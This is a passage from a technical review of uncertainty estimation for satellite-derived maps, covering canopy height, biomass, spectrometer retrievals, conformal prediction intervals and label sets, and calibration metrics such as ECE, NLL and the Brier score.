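| Quantity | Gaussian RMSE | Within 1σ (68% expected) | Within 2σ (95% expected) | Quantile RMSE | Within 10th–90th percentile (80% expected) |
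|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building height | 2.56 m | 68% | 94% | 2.37 m | 82% |
| Canopy height | 2.33 m | 82% | 94% | 2.54 m | 79% |
| Biomass | 30.1 t | 75% | 96% | 32.7 t | 82% |

Adding error ranges barely reduced accuracy. On buildings, the quantile model's RMSE was 0.02 m higher than an earlier model's without error ranges, and on biomass, the Gaussian model slightly beat the best earlier model on the same benchmark.

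Coverage was close to the expected values, but the quantile figures are inflated because Yadav and colleagues also counted true values up to 1 m outside a height interval or 10 t outside a biomass interval as covered. In the Gaussian results for canopy height, the errors fit a normal distribution poorly. If 82% of normally distributed errors fell within one σ, about 99% would fall within two, but only 94% did. Most errors were therefore smaller than expected from σ, and a few were much larger.

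For buildings and biomass, the quantile intervals usually extended further above the median than below it. Suppose a building has a median height of 12 m and an interval from 10 to 20 m. A symmetric interval of the same width would run from 7 to 17 m. Its upper limit would be 3 m too low for someone planning a drone route, and its lower limit would be 3 m lower than necessary for someone who needs a cautious minimum. A carbon project that must not overstate its biomass would likewise get an unnecessarily low minimum from a symmetric interval.

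Both models are single networks tested in the countries they were trained on, so the results don't show how reliable their error ranges would be in an unfamiliar forest.

### The global canopy map and later checks of its error bars

In *A high-resolution canopy height model of the Earth*, Lang, Jetz and colleagues (2022) mapped canopy height worldwide at 10 m resolution, with error ranges. They trained five networks with Gaussian outputs on Sentinel-2 images, using 600 million labels from GEDI, a lidar instrument on the International Space Station that samples heights in scattered spots.

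For each location they processed ten images from different dates, each with one network picked at random, so the ensemble took no more computation than a single network. They then weighted each prediction by the inverse of its variance, so a prediction with a σ of 2 m counted nine times as much as one with a σ of 6 m. The map had an RMSE of 6.0 m on held-out GEDI labels. Removing the 20% of estimates with the widest ranges lowered the RMSE to 5.2 m, so the ranges helped to find bad estimates.

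Lang and colleagues reported that calibration, meaning how well the ranges matched the actual errors, varied between types of vegetation. They also found that the weighting had worsened calibration for standard deviations (σ) below 4 m. This is plausible, because the weighting favours the image with the smallest σ even when that σ is too small. They suggested recalibrating the ranges for each region and use.

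Four years later, *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, 2026) tested the ranges on about 49,000 GEDI labels. Intervals that should have contained 90% of the labels contained 64%, and the 80% intervals contained 58%. The 90% intervals from the paper's own quantile model contained 88% of the labels and averaged 6.5 m wide, compared with 12.8 m for the earlier 90% intervals.

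The comparison somewhat favours the newer model. It extends a network that Pauls and Gieseke had helped to build, and that network learned from GEDI heights prepared in the same way as the test labels, whereas Lang and colleagues had derived their own heights from the raw laser signals. Still, this difference in labels seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The normal distribution does not explain it either, because when Schrödter and colleagues put a Gaussian output on their own network, its 90% intervals contained 93% of the labels.

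Yadav and colleagues found the global map's ranges about wide enough in Finland, using airborne lidar as the reference. The map's heights were poor there, with an RMSE of 5.54 m, but 79% of the true values lay within one σ and 94% within two. All of Finland lies north of GEDI's limit at 51.6° latitude. Lang and colleagues had noted high uncertainty in Alaska and north-western Canada, which are also beyond the limit, so the ensemble's ranges may be wider in Finland for the same reason. Because the other check found the ranges far too narrow, anyone using them needs local reference data. The same data can be used to adjust the intervals to a chosen coverage by conformal prediction, which a later section explains.

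The newer studies differ on whether a Gaussian or a quantile output is better for canopy height. Yadav and colleagues found the Gaussian model more accurate, but Schrödter and colleagues reported a mean absolute error of 1.90 m with quantiles and 2.17 m with a Gaussian. The labels may explain this, because spaceborne lidar produces some wildly wrong heights and a median is less sensitive to those than a mean.

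### Why tall forest has the largest errors

Sunlight reflects mainly off the upper leaves, so once the crowns have closed, a forest can grow from 30 to 45 m with little change in colour. Sentinel-1's radar waves, about 5 cm long, mostly scatter off leaves and small branches near the top and rarely reach the trunks, which hold most of the wood. The signal has saturated, meaning it no longer responds to the quantity being mapped. According to Lang and colleagues, height estimates in earlier maps levelled off at 25 to 30 m. Their networks took neighbouring pixels into account because image texture, such as the pattern of crowns and shadows, still carries some information about height.

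Saturation causes errors even in a perfectly trained model. Suppose ten stands of trees look identical from space, but nine are 30 m tall and one is 45 m. The model minimizes the Gaussian loss by predicting a mean of 31.5 m and a σ of 4.5 m for all ten. This describes the group fairly, and nine of the ten stands lie within one σ of the mean. But the tallest stand is three σ above it, and the model will underestimate every stand like it by 13.5 m.

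Schrödter and colleagues found this pattern in their quantile model. Coverage was right in every group when they grouped pixels by predicted height, but when they grouped them by true height, fewer than 70% of trees taller than 30 m fell below the predicted 95th percentile. Coverage can therefore be good overall but poor in the forests that store the most carbon.

The size of the error depends on the region and the map. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) reports average underestimates in its São Paulo test areas of 2.0 m for canopy 20–30 m tall, 6.5 m for canopy 30–40 m tall, and 16.4 m for canopy above 40 m. At Rio Claro, another Brazilian site, the underestimate above 40 m was only 7.4 m. A global map from Meta and the World Resources Institute underestimated tall canopy more strongly. *Sub-Meter Tree Height Mapping of California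 using Aerial Images* (2023) compared older global maps with airborne lidar at 42 sites in California. Heights in an earlier map made from half-metre satellite images levelled off below 45 m, while those from Lang and colleagues roughly followed the lidar, but not linearly.

In the Finnish tests, both of Yadav and colleagues' models saturated at a canopy height of about 37 m and a biomass of about 500 t. Their error ranges widened beyond those points but still missed many of the true values.

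Lang and colleagues tried to correct the heights themselves by giving rare tall trees more weight in a final round of training. This reduced the underestimation of tall canopy but made the model slightly overestimate low canopy. They retrained only the layer that outputs the mean, because retraining the variance layer as well made the predicted variances less well calibrated.

### Errors in the reference heights

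A GEDI measurement covers a circle about 25 m across, and its reported position has a standard error of about 10 m. Near a forest edge, a height measured among trees can therefore end up as the label for a field. Slopes can also make bare rock look like tall vegetation, because the ground within one circle spans about 14 m in elevation on a 30° slope. Schrödter and colleagues found cropland where the GEDI height was above 30 m but their model's 90th percentile was below 10 m, and the model was probably right.

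The heights are also estimates. Lang and colleagues took theirs from another deep ensemble, described in *Global canopy height regression and uncertainty estimation from GEDI LIDAR waveforms* (2021). It infers height from the shape of the returning laser pulse and attaches an uncertainty to each result. The Finnish biomass labels came from equations that convert lidar measurements, including canopy height, into tonnes. An error in such an equation affects both the training and test labels, so biomass intervals can cover 80% of the test labels and still miss the true biomass.

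Random label errors widen the learned range. If the heights of similar-looking trees have a standard deviation of 3 m and the lidar adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 m, the network learns a standard deviation of 5 m, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25). That range is right for the next lidar measurement but too wide for the tree's actual height. As with class labels, systematic errors may not widen the range. If the labels overstate tree height on slopes, the prediction shifts upward instead. For this reason, Gou and colleagues call the lack of ground truth a major barrier to checking uncertainties in satellite products.

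More accurate GEDI positions help models map tree height. *High-resolution canopy height map in the Landes forest (France)* (2022) compared models trained on two releases of GEDI data, with position errors of about 20 and 10 m. The more precise release gave a cleaner map with less blurring at forest edges. Schrödter and colleagues instead let the training software move each line of GEDI measurements by up to one pixel to match the predictions. This narrowed the 90% intervals by about a tenth, but coverage fell by three percentage points. Even with this correction, their 80% intervals contained only 70% of the labels at forest edges, compared with 78% elsewhere.

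### Error ranges from physics: the EMIT spectrometer

Some satellite products get their error ranges without labels. NASA's EMIT, a hyperspectral instrument on the International Space Station, measures light in 285 bands to map minerals in dusty regions. Its atmospheric correction can propagate the measurement's uncertainty to the surface reflectance.

Leung, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the accuracy of Gaussian approximations in VSWIR imaging spectroscopy retrievals*, set out the physics for this kind of instrument. For a surface reflectance x, the light in one band is

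$$y = \frac{\phi\, e}{\pi}\left[\rho + \frac{t\,x}{1 - s\,x}\right] + \text{noise}$$

Here e is the incoming sunlight, φ is the cosine of the sun's angle from the vertical, ρ is light that the air scatters back before it reaches the ground, t is the share the air transmits, and s accounts for light bouncing between ground and air. The values of ρ, t and s depend on haze and water vapour, which the software estimates together with the reflectance. The software also uses a prior, a range of plausible reflectances taken from a library of measured spectra.

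The operational method, optimal estimation, finds the most probable combination and approximates the uncertainty around it with a normal distribution. For a single band with a known atmosphere, this reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{k^2}{\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}$$

where k is the change in measured light per unit of reflectance. Take a measurement error of 1 unit and a prior standard deviation of 0.1. In a clear band with k = 100, σ is 0.01. In a band where water vapour absorbs most of the light and k = 5, it is 0.089, so the measurement has added almost nothing to the prior.

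Leung and colleagues included 0.1 to 0.2% for sensor noise in the measurement error (they put the signal at 500 to 1,000 times the noise), 1% for instrument calibration, and a further amount for errors in the atmospheric model.

They then tested the normal approximation on four spectra from an airborne instrument, comparing it with a slower method that draws millions of samples from the exact distribution. The reflectances agreed to within 6%, but the variances differed considerably. For three of the four spectra, the approximation gave too wide a range, mainly at wavelengths below 1,000 nm. In one case it also gave a probability of almost one half to a negative amount of haze, which is impossible.

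Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling*, nevertheless describe the error ranges from optimal estimation as widely understood to be too narrow. Both findings can be true, because Leung and colleagues changed the calculation but kept the same atmospheric model and list of errors, while Zheng and colleagues are concerned with errors the list omits, such as wrong fixed settings and flaws in the atmospheric model itself.

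For EMIT, Zheng and colleagues estimate the error by simulating the whole measurement many times. They start from a real retrieved scene and use a statistical model to generate many plausible versions of the ground. An atmospheric model turns each version into the light a sensor would record. Retrieving reflectance with that same model would treat it as perfect, so they first alter the simulated light by ratios between other simulations and the real measurement. The usual software then processes every altered scene, producing pairs of known and retrieved reflectances, from which they estimate how far the truth may lie from a given retrieval. The ratios also include differences between the simulated and real ground, so they do not measure model error alone. With 100 simulations, the method takes 100 times as much computation as normal processing, and the paper gives no coverage figures for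 it.

Field measurements suggest that EMIT's total errors are small. *An Accuracy Assessment of the Surface Reflectance Product* (Coleman, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) compared EMIT's reflectance estimates with measurements from spectrometers on the ground. The standard error was 1.0 percentage point of reflectance for measurements at the same time, and 2.7 points for measurements on different dates and at different times of day. EMIT's reported uncertainty could explain most of the differences when added to the errors from the field instruments and from the mismatch in the areas measured. Because the total includes these other errors, it is only a loose check on EMIT's own ranges.

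A physical error range can be computed for places nobody has visited, but it covers only the errors someone thought to include. A learned range can also cover unidentified errors, as long as they appear in the labels and the new scene resembles the training data. A biomass model that uses EMIT reflectances would need both. One way to combine them is to draw several reflectance images from the physical uncertainty, run the model on each, and add the variance between the results to the variance the model predicts. The draws must keep errors linked across bands and neighbouring pixels, because a wrong haze estimate shifts them together. These shared errors matter even more when pixels are summed over an area.

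## Conformal prediction: label sets and intervals with a stated error rate

Users with local reference data can widen error ranges that are too narrow, such as those of the global canopy map. Conformal prediction makes this kind of correction with a mathematical guarantee. It works on the outputs of any trained model and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. It turns a classifier's output into a set of labels, such as {water, wetland}, and a regression output into an interval.

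### From held-out labels to a threshold

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that played no part in training, known as calibration cases. With 999 of them and a chosen error rate α of 10%, the steps for a land-cover label are:

1. Run the trained model on the 999 cases and give each the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true label.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up if necessary. Here that is 1,000 × 0.9, so the 900th smallest score is the threshold.
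3. For a new pixel, compute 1 − p for every class and put each class that does not exceed the threshold into the set.

If the 900th score is 0.79, a class needs a probability of at least 0.21 to enter the set. *Quantifying uncertainty in land-use land-cover classification using conformal statistics* (Valle, Izbicki and Leite, 2023) illustrates this cut-off with five classes. A pixel with 0.85 for one class gets only that label, and a pixel with 0.40 for each of two classes gets both. A pixel with 0.20 for every class gets an empty set.

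For a numeric value, the simplest score is the absolute error. If the 900th smallest error is 6 m, every predicted height gets a range of ±6 m, which is too wide for shrubs and too narrow for tall forest. Conformalised quantile regression, which *Uncertainty Quantification of Soil Organic Carbon Estimation from Remote Sensing Data* (2024) sets out for soil mapping, keeps the widths different. It starts from a predicted lower and upper percentile and scores how far the true value y lies outside them:

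$$E = \max(q_{\text{low}} - y,\; y - q_{\text{high}})$$

For a predicted interval of 10 to 20 m, a 23 m tree scores 3. A 14 m tree scores −4, because it lies 4 m inside the nearer limit. The method then moves both ends of every new interval outward by the 900th smallest score. A value of 2 m would turn 10–20 m into 8–22 m, and a negative value would narrow the interval.

### What the guarantee covers

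The guarantee needs the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, ties aside. It falls within the threshold if its rank is 900 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. In general, for a new input X with true value Y and a prediction set C(X),

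$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The coverage guarantee holds even when the model is inaccurate. A poor model produces large sets, and a set that lists every class always contains the true one, so coverage means little without the average set size.

The probability is an average over new cases and over possible draws of the calibration cases, so coverage with any single calibration set can be above or below the target. Valle, Leite and colleagues (2024) give a formula for this spread in *Local uncertainty maps for land-use/land-cover classification without remote sensing and modeling work*. With 999 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution, which has a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. They calculate that a user with a 95% target needs 785 calibration pixels to keep coverage between 93% and 97% with 99% probability.

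### Three maps in Google Earth Engine

*Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* (Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2024) presents tools that run conformal prediction inside Google Earth Engine, a widely used platform for processing satellite data. It also reviews the platform's main and community catalogues. Of 89 datasets made with machine learning, only 20 (22.5%) cited studies that had quantified uncertainty, and only two of those studies had at least partly checked whether the uncertainty estimates were reliable.

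They tried the tools on three maps:

| Map | How they divided the labels | Target | Coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic World, global land cover in nine classes | 409 labelled images, at random | 90% | 89% | 2.5 classes |
| Canopy height in Africa | By country | 95% | 95.15% | 9.28 m |
| Invasive trees in South Africa | At random | 90% | 92% | 1.53 classes |

The Dynamic World sets are large because the map's single labels matched the experts' labels only 73.8% of the time. The canopy result is the strongest test of the three because the test countries supplied no calibration data. But it comes from one random split of one continent's countries, and the overall figure could hide poor coverage in a single country.

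Singh and colleagues suggest sending crews to pixels whose set contains only pine, on the grounds that these are pine with 90% probability. The guarantee does not support this, because the 90% applies to all sets together. If 30% of sets listed every class, and were therefore always right, and the rest listed one class, only 86% of the single-label sets would need to be right for the overall rate to reach 90%. The rate could be even lower for sets containing only pine. A user who plans to act on single-label sets has to measure their accuracy separately.

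Conformal prediction doesn't necessarily make a model better at ranking its doubtful pixels either. *Uncertainty quantification for LiDAR-based maps of ditches and natural streams* (Westphal, Lidberg and colleagues, 2025) compares two conformal methods with plain network probabilities and Monte Carlo dropout on lidar elevation data. The plain probabilities were best for finding misclassified cases. One conformal method produced the best map when only confident pixels were kept, but at 90% confidence that map left out 40% of the area.

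Many map producers clean up their maps after classification, for example by relabelling isolated pixels to match their neighbours. Singh and colleagues advise against this where possible, because relabelling leaves the probabilities unchanged, which makes the sets larger than necessary. Valle and colleagues expect conformal sets to remain valid under any clean-up rules. Both can be right if the calibration pixels and new pixels go through identical steps. Even then, the cleaned map may show a label that is missing from the pixel's set.

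### Thousands of pixels from twenty scenes

Exchangeable cases do not have to be independent. If someone labels pixels at random locations in one image and uses a random half of them for calibration, the two halves are exchangeable even if neighbouring pixels are very similar. The guarantee then applies to other random pixels in that image, but not directly to pixels from an image that supplied no calibration data.

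A typical calibration set might have 500 labelled pixels from each of 20 scenes, or 10,000 in all. A haze layer or an unusual soil affects many pixels in a scene at once, so their sets tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of pixels, m is the number per scene, and ρ is the correlation between two pixels of the same scene. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 reduces the 10,000 pixels to about 196. Labelling every pixel in the 20 scenes would not raise the figure above 200, whereas labelling 20 more scenes would roughly double it. The standard deviation of coverage is then about 2 points, compared with the 0.3 points that the raw pixel count implies.

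Average coverage across scenes may also differ greatly from coverage in a single scene. If the label sets contain the true label for 95% of pixels in each of 18 clear scenes and 45% in each of two hazy ones, average coverage is 90%, but a relief agency mapping a hazy scene gets 45%.

One cautious remedy is to calibrate on a single random pixel from each scene. If the scenes are exchangeable, the guarantee holds again for a random pixel in a new scene. With 20 scenes and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 19th smallest score. But coverage varies from one such draw to another with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so reliable thresholds need hundreds of scenes.

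Singh, Robinson and colleagues (2024) wrote in the workshop version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Probabilistic Machine Learning in Earth Observation Using Conformal Prediction* that coverage holds for satellite data despite spatial correlation, citing Valle, Izbicki and Leite. Valle, Izbicki and Leite had classified Landsat images of the Amazon around the Transamazon highway into four classes. Their 4,346 reference points fell into ten spatial blocks. They held out each block in turn and used the other nine for training and calibration. Sets with a 90% coverage target contained the true label 95% of the time, and sets with an 80% target did so 82% of the time.

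This is good evidence for maps made in the same way. The points came from a stratified random sample averaging at most one point per 18 km², so few were near-copies of each other. For each held-out block, the calibration points came from the same part of the Amazon, the same year and the same labelling project. Valle and colleagues also kept only points on which three analysts agreed, which probably removed many ambiguous pixels. The result would not transfer to densely labelled tiles from a few places, or to a region without any reference points. Valle and colleagues warn that strong spatial correlation may break the guarantee, and they suggest comparing the target coverage with the coverage measured on spatially separated test data.

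In hyperspectral images, correlation between neighbours can help to make the sets smaller. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification*, blend each pixel's score for a class with the average score that its neighbours get for the same class:

$$V_i(y) = (1-\lambda)\,S_i(y) + \frac{\lambda}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} S_j(y)$$

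Here S is the original score, N is the group of neighbouring pixels, and λ, set to 0.5, controls the blend. Neighbours usually share a class, so the true label keeps a low score while the scores of wrong labels tend to rise. On Indian Pines, a standard image with 16 classes, the average set from one network shrank from 5.73 to 3.27 labels at a 5% error rate, with coverage of about 95%. The sets shrank in 70 of 72 comparisons across three images, four networks, three scores and two error rates.

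Liu and colleagues also prove that the scores stay exchangeable even though the network's input windows overlap the calibration and test pixels. The proof requires the known labels to be at random positions in the image. Each of their three datasets is a single image, so the results don't measure coverage on the sensor's next image.

### Carrying a threshold to a new region

Valle, Leite and colleagues compared local and national calibration data for label sets built from Dynamic World's class probabilities in eight Brazilian states. They calibrated each state's sets once with 1,000 points from that state and once with 10,000 points from all over Brazil. The state points gave coverage close to the 90% target, while the national points, though more numerous, often gave coverage that was too high or too low.

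The reason is that the thresholds differed between states. For "built" to enter a pixel's label set, it needed a probability of at least 0.69 in Amazonas but only 0.05 in Mato Grosso do Sul. Applying the Amazonas threshold in Mato Grosso do Sul would leave "built" out of the sets of many built-up pixels. Part of the difference may come from matching Dynamic World's classes to those of the Brazilian reference data, but a user would face the same problem. Singh and colleagues had proposed publishing Dynamic World thresholds so that new users could skip calibration, but these results suggest that a single global list would be unreliable locally.

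How far away calibration points can be before coverage gets worse depends on the class. For Mato Grosso do Sul, coverage for trees got worse once calibration points came from more than 400 km outside the state, while coverage for grass remained stable up to about 1,200 km.

When local labels are scarce, one option is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new region. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight as

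$$w(x) = \frac{dP_{\text{test}}(x)}{dP(x)}$$

which is how common an input x is in the new region relative to the calibration data. If steep ground makes up 30% of the new region but 10% of the calibration cases, each steep case gets a weight of 3. The threshold is then a weighted quantile. Coverage is valid if the weights are right and if the same image implies the same label probabilities in both places. A move from European farmland to a mangrove delta fails on both counts, because brightness means something different there and no calibration case resembles a mangrove.

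Geographic versions of conformal prediction give more weight to calibration cases nearer the new location. Lou, Luo and Meng (2025), in *GeoConformal Prediction*, reported coverage of 93.67% with such a method, compared with at most 81.00% for bootstrapping (retraining on resampled data) after 2,000 runs. They were predicting house prices, so these figures are weak evidence about satellite maps. Distance also only approximates the correct weight. A nearby mountain may be a worse guide to a valley than another valley 300 km away. Heavy weighting also reduces the number of cases that contribute meaningfully to the calibration.

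Another option is to calibrate separately on several regions and give each pixel the union of the resulting sets. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove that the union reaches the target coverage in each region and in any mixture of them, even if nobody knows which region a pixel came from. The guarantee does not extend to regions outside the original list. Pooling all the calibration data guarantees the target only for the pool's own mixture of regions. Because the union can be large, Yang and Jin also train a score that keeps it smaller.

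Coverage can differ between regions even when every region supplies calibration data. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a method designed for mixed sources on satellite images from five world regions, where each image had one of 62 land-use labels. Overall coverage was 88.59% against a target of 90%, with a median of about seven labels per set. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe.

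### How a good average hides a rare class

Suppose 950 of 1,000 pixels are forest and 50 are wetland. If the label sets contain the right label for 94% of the forest pixels and 14% of the wetland pixels, they cover 893 + 7 = 900 pixels, which meets the 90% target. A single threshold depends mostly on the common class. Because the training data contain few wetlands, the model gives the wetland label a low probability even where it is correct, and the threshold usually excludes it.

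Something close to this happened in the Amazon study. The class "natural (other)", which combined savanna, grassland and similar vegetation, made up about 2% of the reference points. The final map assigned it to 208,659 pixels, of which 208,573 had empty sets. Every non-empty set contained a single label, so the sets can have included the right label for at most 86 pixels of this class. Missing the whole class lowers average coverage by only about two percentage points.

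The classifier's high accuracy also contributed to the empty sets. Its single labels were 96% accurate, so the procedure could leave some pixels without any label and still meet the 90% target. Valle and colleagues read an empty set as a sign of high uncertainty, which is reasonable, but the number of empty sets depends on the chosen target as well as on the pixels.

Class-conditional conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each class k from calibration cases of that class alone. The guarantee then holds within every class:

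$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = k\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

In the eight Brazilian states, using a separate threshold for each class brought coverage close to 90% for every class, while the single threshold covered some classes too often and others too rarely. Separate thresholds require more labels, because each class needs the 785 pixels that Valle, Leite and colleagues calculated, and rare classes are the hardest to find. The sets are also larger where classes are easily confused. Averaged over the states, sets for crops contained 2.59 of the six classes and often included grass, while sets for trees contained 1.66.

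The results can look odd on a map because a label set can leave out the class with the highest probability. In an example from Valle and colleagues, three classes have probability thresholds of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1. A pixel with probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 gets only the third label, although the model gives the second class three times the probability. Pixels that truly belong to the second class usually get more than 0.8 for that class, so 0.60 is unusually low.

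Class-conditional sets, which use a separate threshold for each class, also keep their coverage when the mix of classes changes, as long as pixels within each class still look the same. With a single threshold, coverage in the example above would fall from 90% to 62% if wetland grew from 5% to 40% of the pixels. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this kind of failure by resampling a test set to change its class mix.

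An ecosystem map with dozens of classes may never have enough labels for each class. Tregubova, Clappe and colleagues (2026) are adapting class-specific coverage to classes arranged in a hierarchy and have tried this on a 2024 map of Oslo-Viken in Norway. A hierarchy can make long sets more useful, because if a pixel's set contains only types of forest, the map can show "forest" with at least the same coverage. The team's conference abstract, *Spatially-explicit uncertainty assessment of ecosystem extent mapping*, describes the approach but gives no coverage figures.

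### Limiting the share of a flood that the map misses

A relief agency may care less about how many labels are wrong than about how much of the flood its map misses. Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to losses of this kind. For each calibration image i, let L be the share of flooded pixels that the map misses when it marks every pixel with a flood probability of at least t. Lowering t can only reduce L. The procedure picks the highest t for which

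$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new image. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the losses can total at most 9, an average of 9.1%. The expected share of missed flood in a new, exchangeable image is then at most 10%. Correlation between pixels within an image does not invalidate this limit, because each image counts as one case. The procedure does not limit false alarms, which increase as t falls, and the share of flood missed in a single image can still exceed 10%.

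*Quantifying and Communicating Uncertainty in SAR-Based Flood Mapping via Density-Aware Neural Networks* (Li, Matgen and Chini, 2026) applies risk control to radar images of flooded buildings, vegetation and bare soil. The network gives no label where an input's features lie far from those in the training data. Elsewhere, it uses entropy to decide which pixels get more than one label. Its measure of unfamiliarity ranked a randomly chosen unfamiliar input above a familiar one 92.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a Bayesian network, 60.3% for a deep ensemble and 50% for guessing.

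At a risk level α of 0.05, withholding answers cut the share of water that the map missed from 36.9% to 28.5%, so the 5% is not a limit on missed water. The label sets reduced a different error, the share of pixels whose set omitted the true label, from 4.4% to 1.6%. In a mostly dry scene, this share can be small even when the map misses much of the flood, because few of the pixels are water. Sets that list both water and land always contain the true label, so an agency would need to know how many pixels got such sets before treating 1.6% as an improvement. It would also have to apply the same withholding rule to its calibration images, because the images that remain after withholding are easier than the full set.

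## Testing whether a reported uncertainty is right

The way to test any uncertainty score is to compare it with the model's errors on labelled cases not used in training, tuning or conformal calibration. There are several such tests, and they work best in sequence because each misses problems that another detects.

### Plotting accuracy against confidence

A reliability diagram groups predictions with similar confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) plots these diagrams for two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The confidence of a five-layer network design from 1998 closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was far above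 its accuracy.

The diagram does not show how many predictions each group contains. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap by its share of the n predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Suppose a test set has 600 pixels with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and 400 pixels with a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.72. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

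That figure depends on the grouping. If all 1,000 pixels formed one group, the average confidence would be 0.85 and the accuracy 0.828. The ECE would then be only 0.022, because the underconfident pixels would partly cancel the overconfident ones. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width, and many later papers do the same. *VOLTA* (2026) describes cumulative measures that don't require choosing groups.

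Chance also contributes to the ECE. If the pixels are independent, the accuracy of the 400 pixels has a standard error of 0.022, so their gap of 0.02 may be noise. The gap of 0.05 among the other 600 is about four standard errors. But suppose those 600 came from 20 scenes, with the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier for conformal calibration. They would then count as about 154 independent pixels, and the same gap would be only about two standard errors.

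Like good average coverage, a low ECE can hide a problem with a rare class. If a model labels 950 pixels dry with a confidence and an accuracy of 0.99, and 50 pixels flooded with a confidence of 0.90 but an accuracy of 0.60, the ECE is only 0.015. A flood map therefore needs a separate check of the pixels labelled flooded.

### A calibrated model can be useless

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without detecting any floods. If 20% of the pixels in a region are flooded, a model that gives every pixel a flood probability of 0.2 will label them all dry with a confidence of 0.8. It is right for 80% of the pixels, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

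Models can have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE) even when their accuracy differs substantially. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 frozen encoders for four satellite and aerial classification datasets. On undamaged images, a simple baseline encoder with no learned features had an average accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 84.7% for the geospatial foundation models, but its ECE was 0.039 and theirs was 0.034.

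### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two other scores penalise uninformative probabilities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the usual training loss computed on test data, and the Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i(y_i), \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k \big(p_{ik} - y_{ik}\big)^2$$

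Here p_i(y_i) is the probability the model gave to the correct class of pixel i, and y_ik is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

A second model gives 800 of 1,000 pixels a flood probability of 0.05 and the other 200 a probability of 0.80. If 40 of the 800 and 160 of the 200 are flooded, this model is perfectly calibrated, as the base-rate model is.

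| Model | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood probability of 0.2 everywhere | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Flood probability of 0.05 or 0.80 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score penalize confident mistakes differently. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, the pixel adds 4.6 to the NLL sum. At 0.0001 it adds 9.2, and there is no upper limit. A pixel can add at most 2 to the Brier sum, so a few wrong reference labels distort it less. Some papers count only one of the two classes in a binary problem, which halves the Brier score, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

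Both scores also improve when the model becomes more accurate, so neither measures only the quality of the uncertainty. They are still worth reporting alongside the ECE. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported both to check that its findings did not depend on the choice of ECE.

### How errors fall as doubtful cases are withheld

In selective prediction, the model makes predictions only where it seems reliable. To test this, an analyst ranks the pixels by confidence, keeps the most confident share, and plots the error rate (the risk) against the share kept (the retention).

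The 1,000 pixels in the ECE example include 172 errors, so the risk at full retention is 17.2%. Keeping only the 600 more confident pixels lowers it to 10%. A perfect ranking would place all 172 errors last, so the risk would stay at zero up to a retention of 82.8%. The base-rate model gives every pixel the same confidence, so discarding pixels is not expected to reduce the risk.

Papers often condense the curve into one number. Lehmann and colleagues report the accuracy at 90% retention and the excess area, which is the area under the model's curve minus the area under the curve of a perfect ranking. On undamaged images the average excess area was 0.038, so the error rate, averaged over all retention levels, was 3.8 percentage points higher than with a perfect ranking. Subtracting the perfect curve removes part of the advantage that accurate models, such as the ensembles in the DeepMind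 comparison, have in this test.

The curve uses only the order of the confidences. A model whose confidences all lie between 0.98 and 0.99 can have an excellent curve and still be badly overconfident, so a good curve does not replace the calibration test.

### Intervals need coverage and width

For tree height or biomass, the first test is whether 80% intervals contain 80% of the true values. A model can pass this test without distinguishing one pixel from another, by giving every pixel the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all heights in the region. Coverage should therefore be reported with the average interval width, as in the earlier comparison of the global canopy map with a newer model.

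When one model has better coverage and the other has narrower intervals, the interval score combines the two. For an interval from l to u with an error rate α and a true value y,

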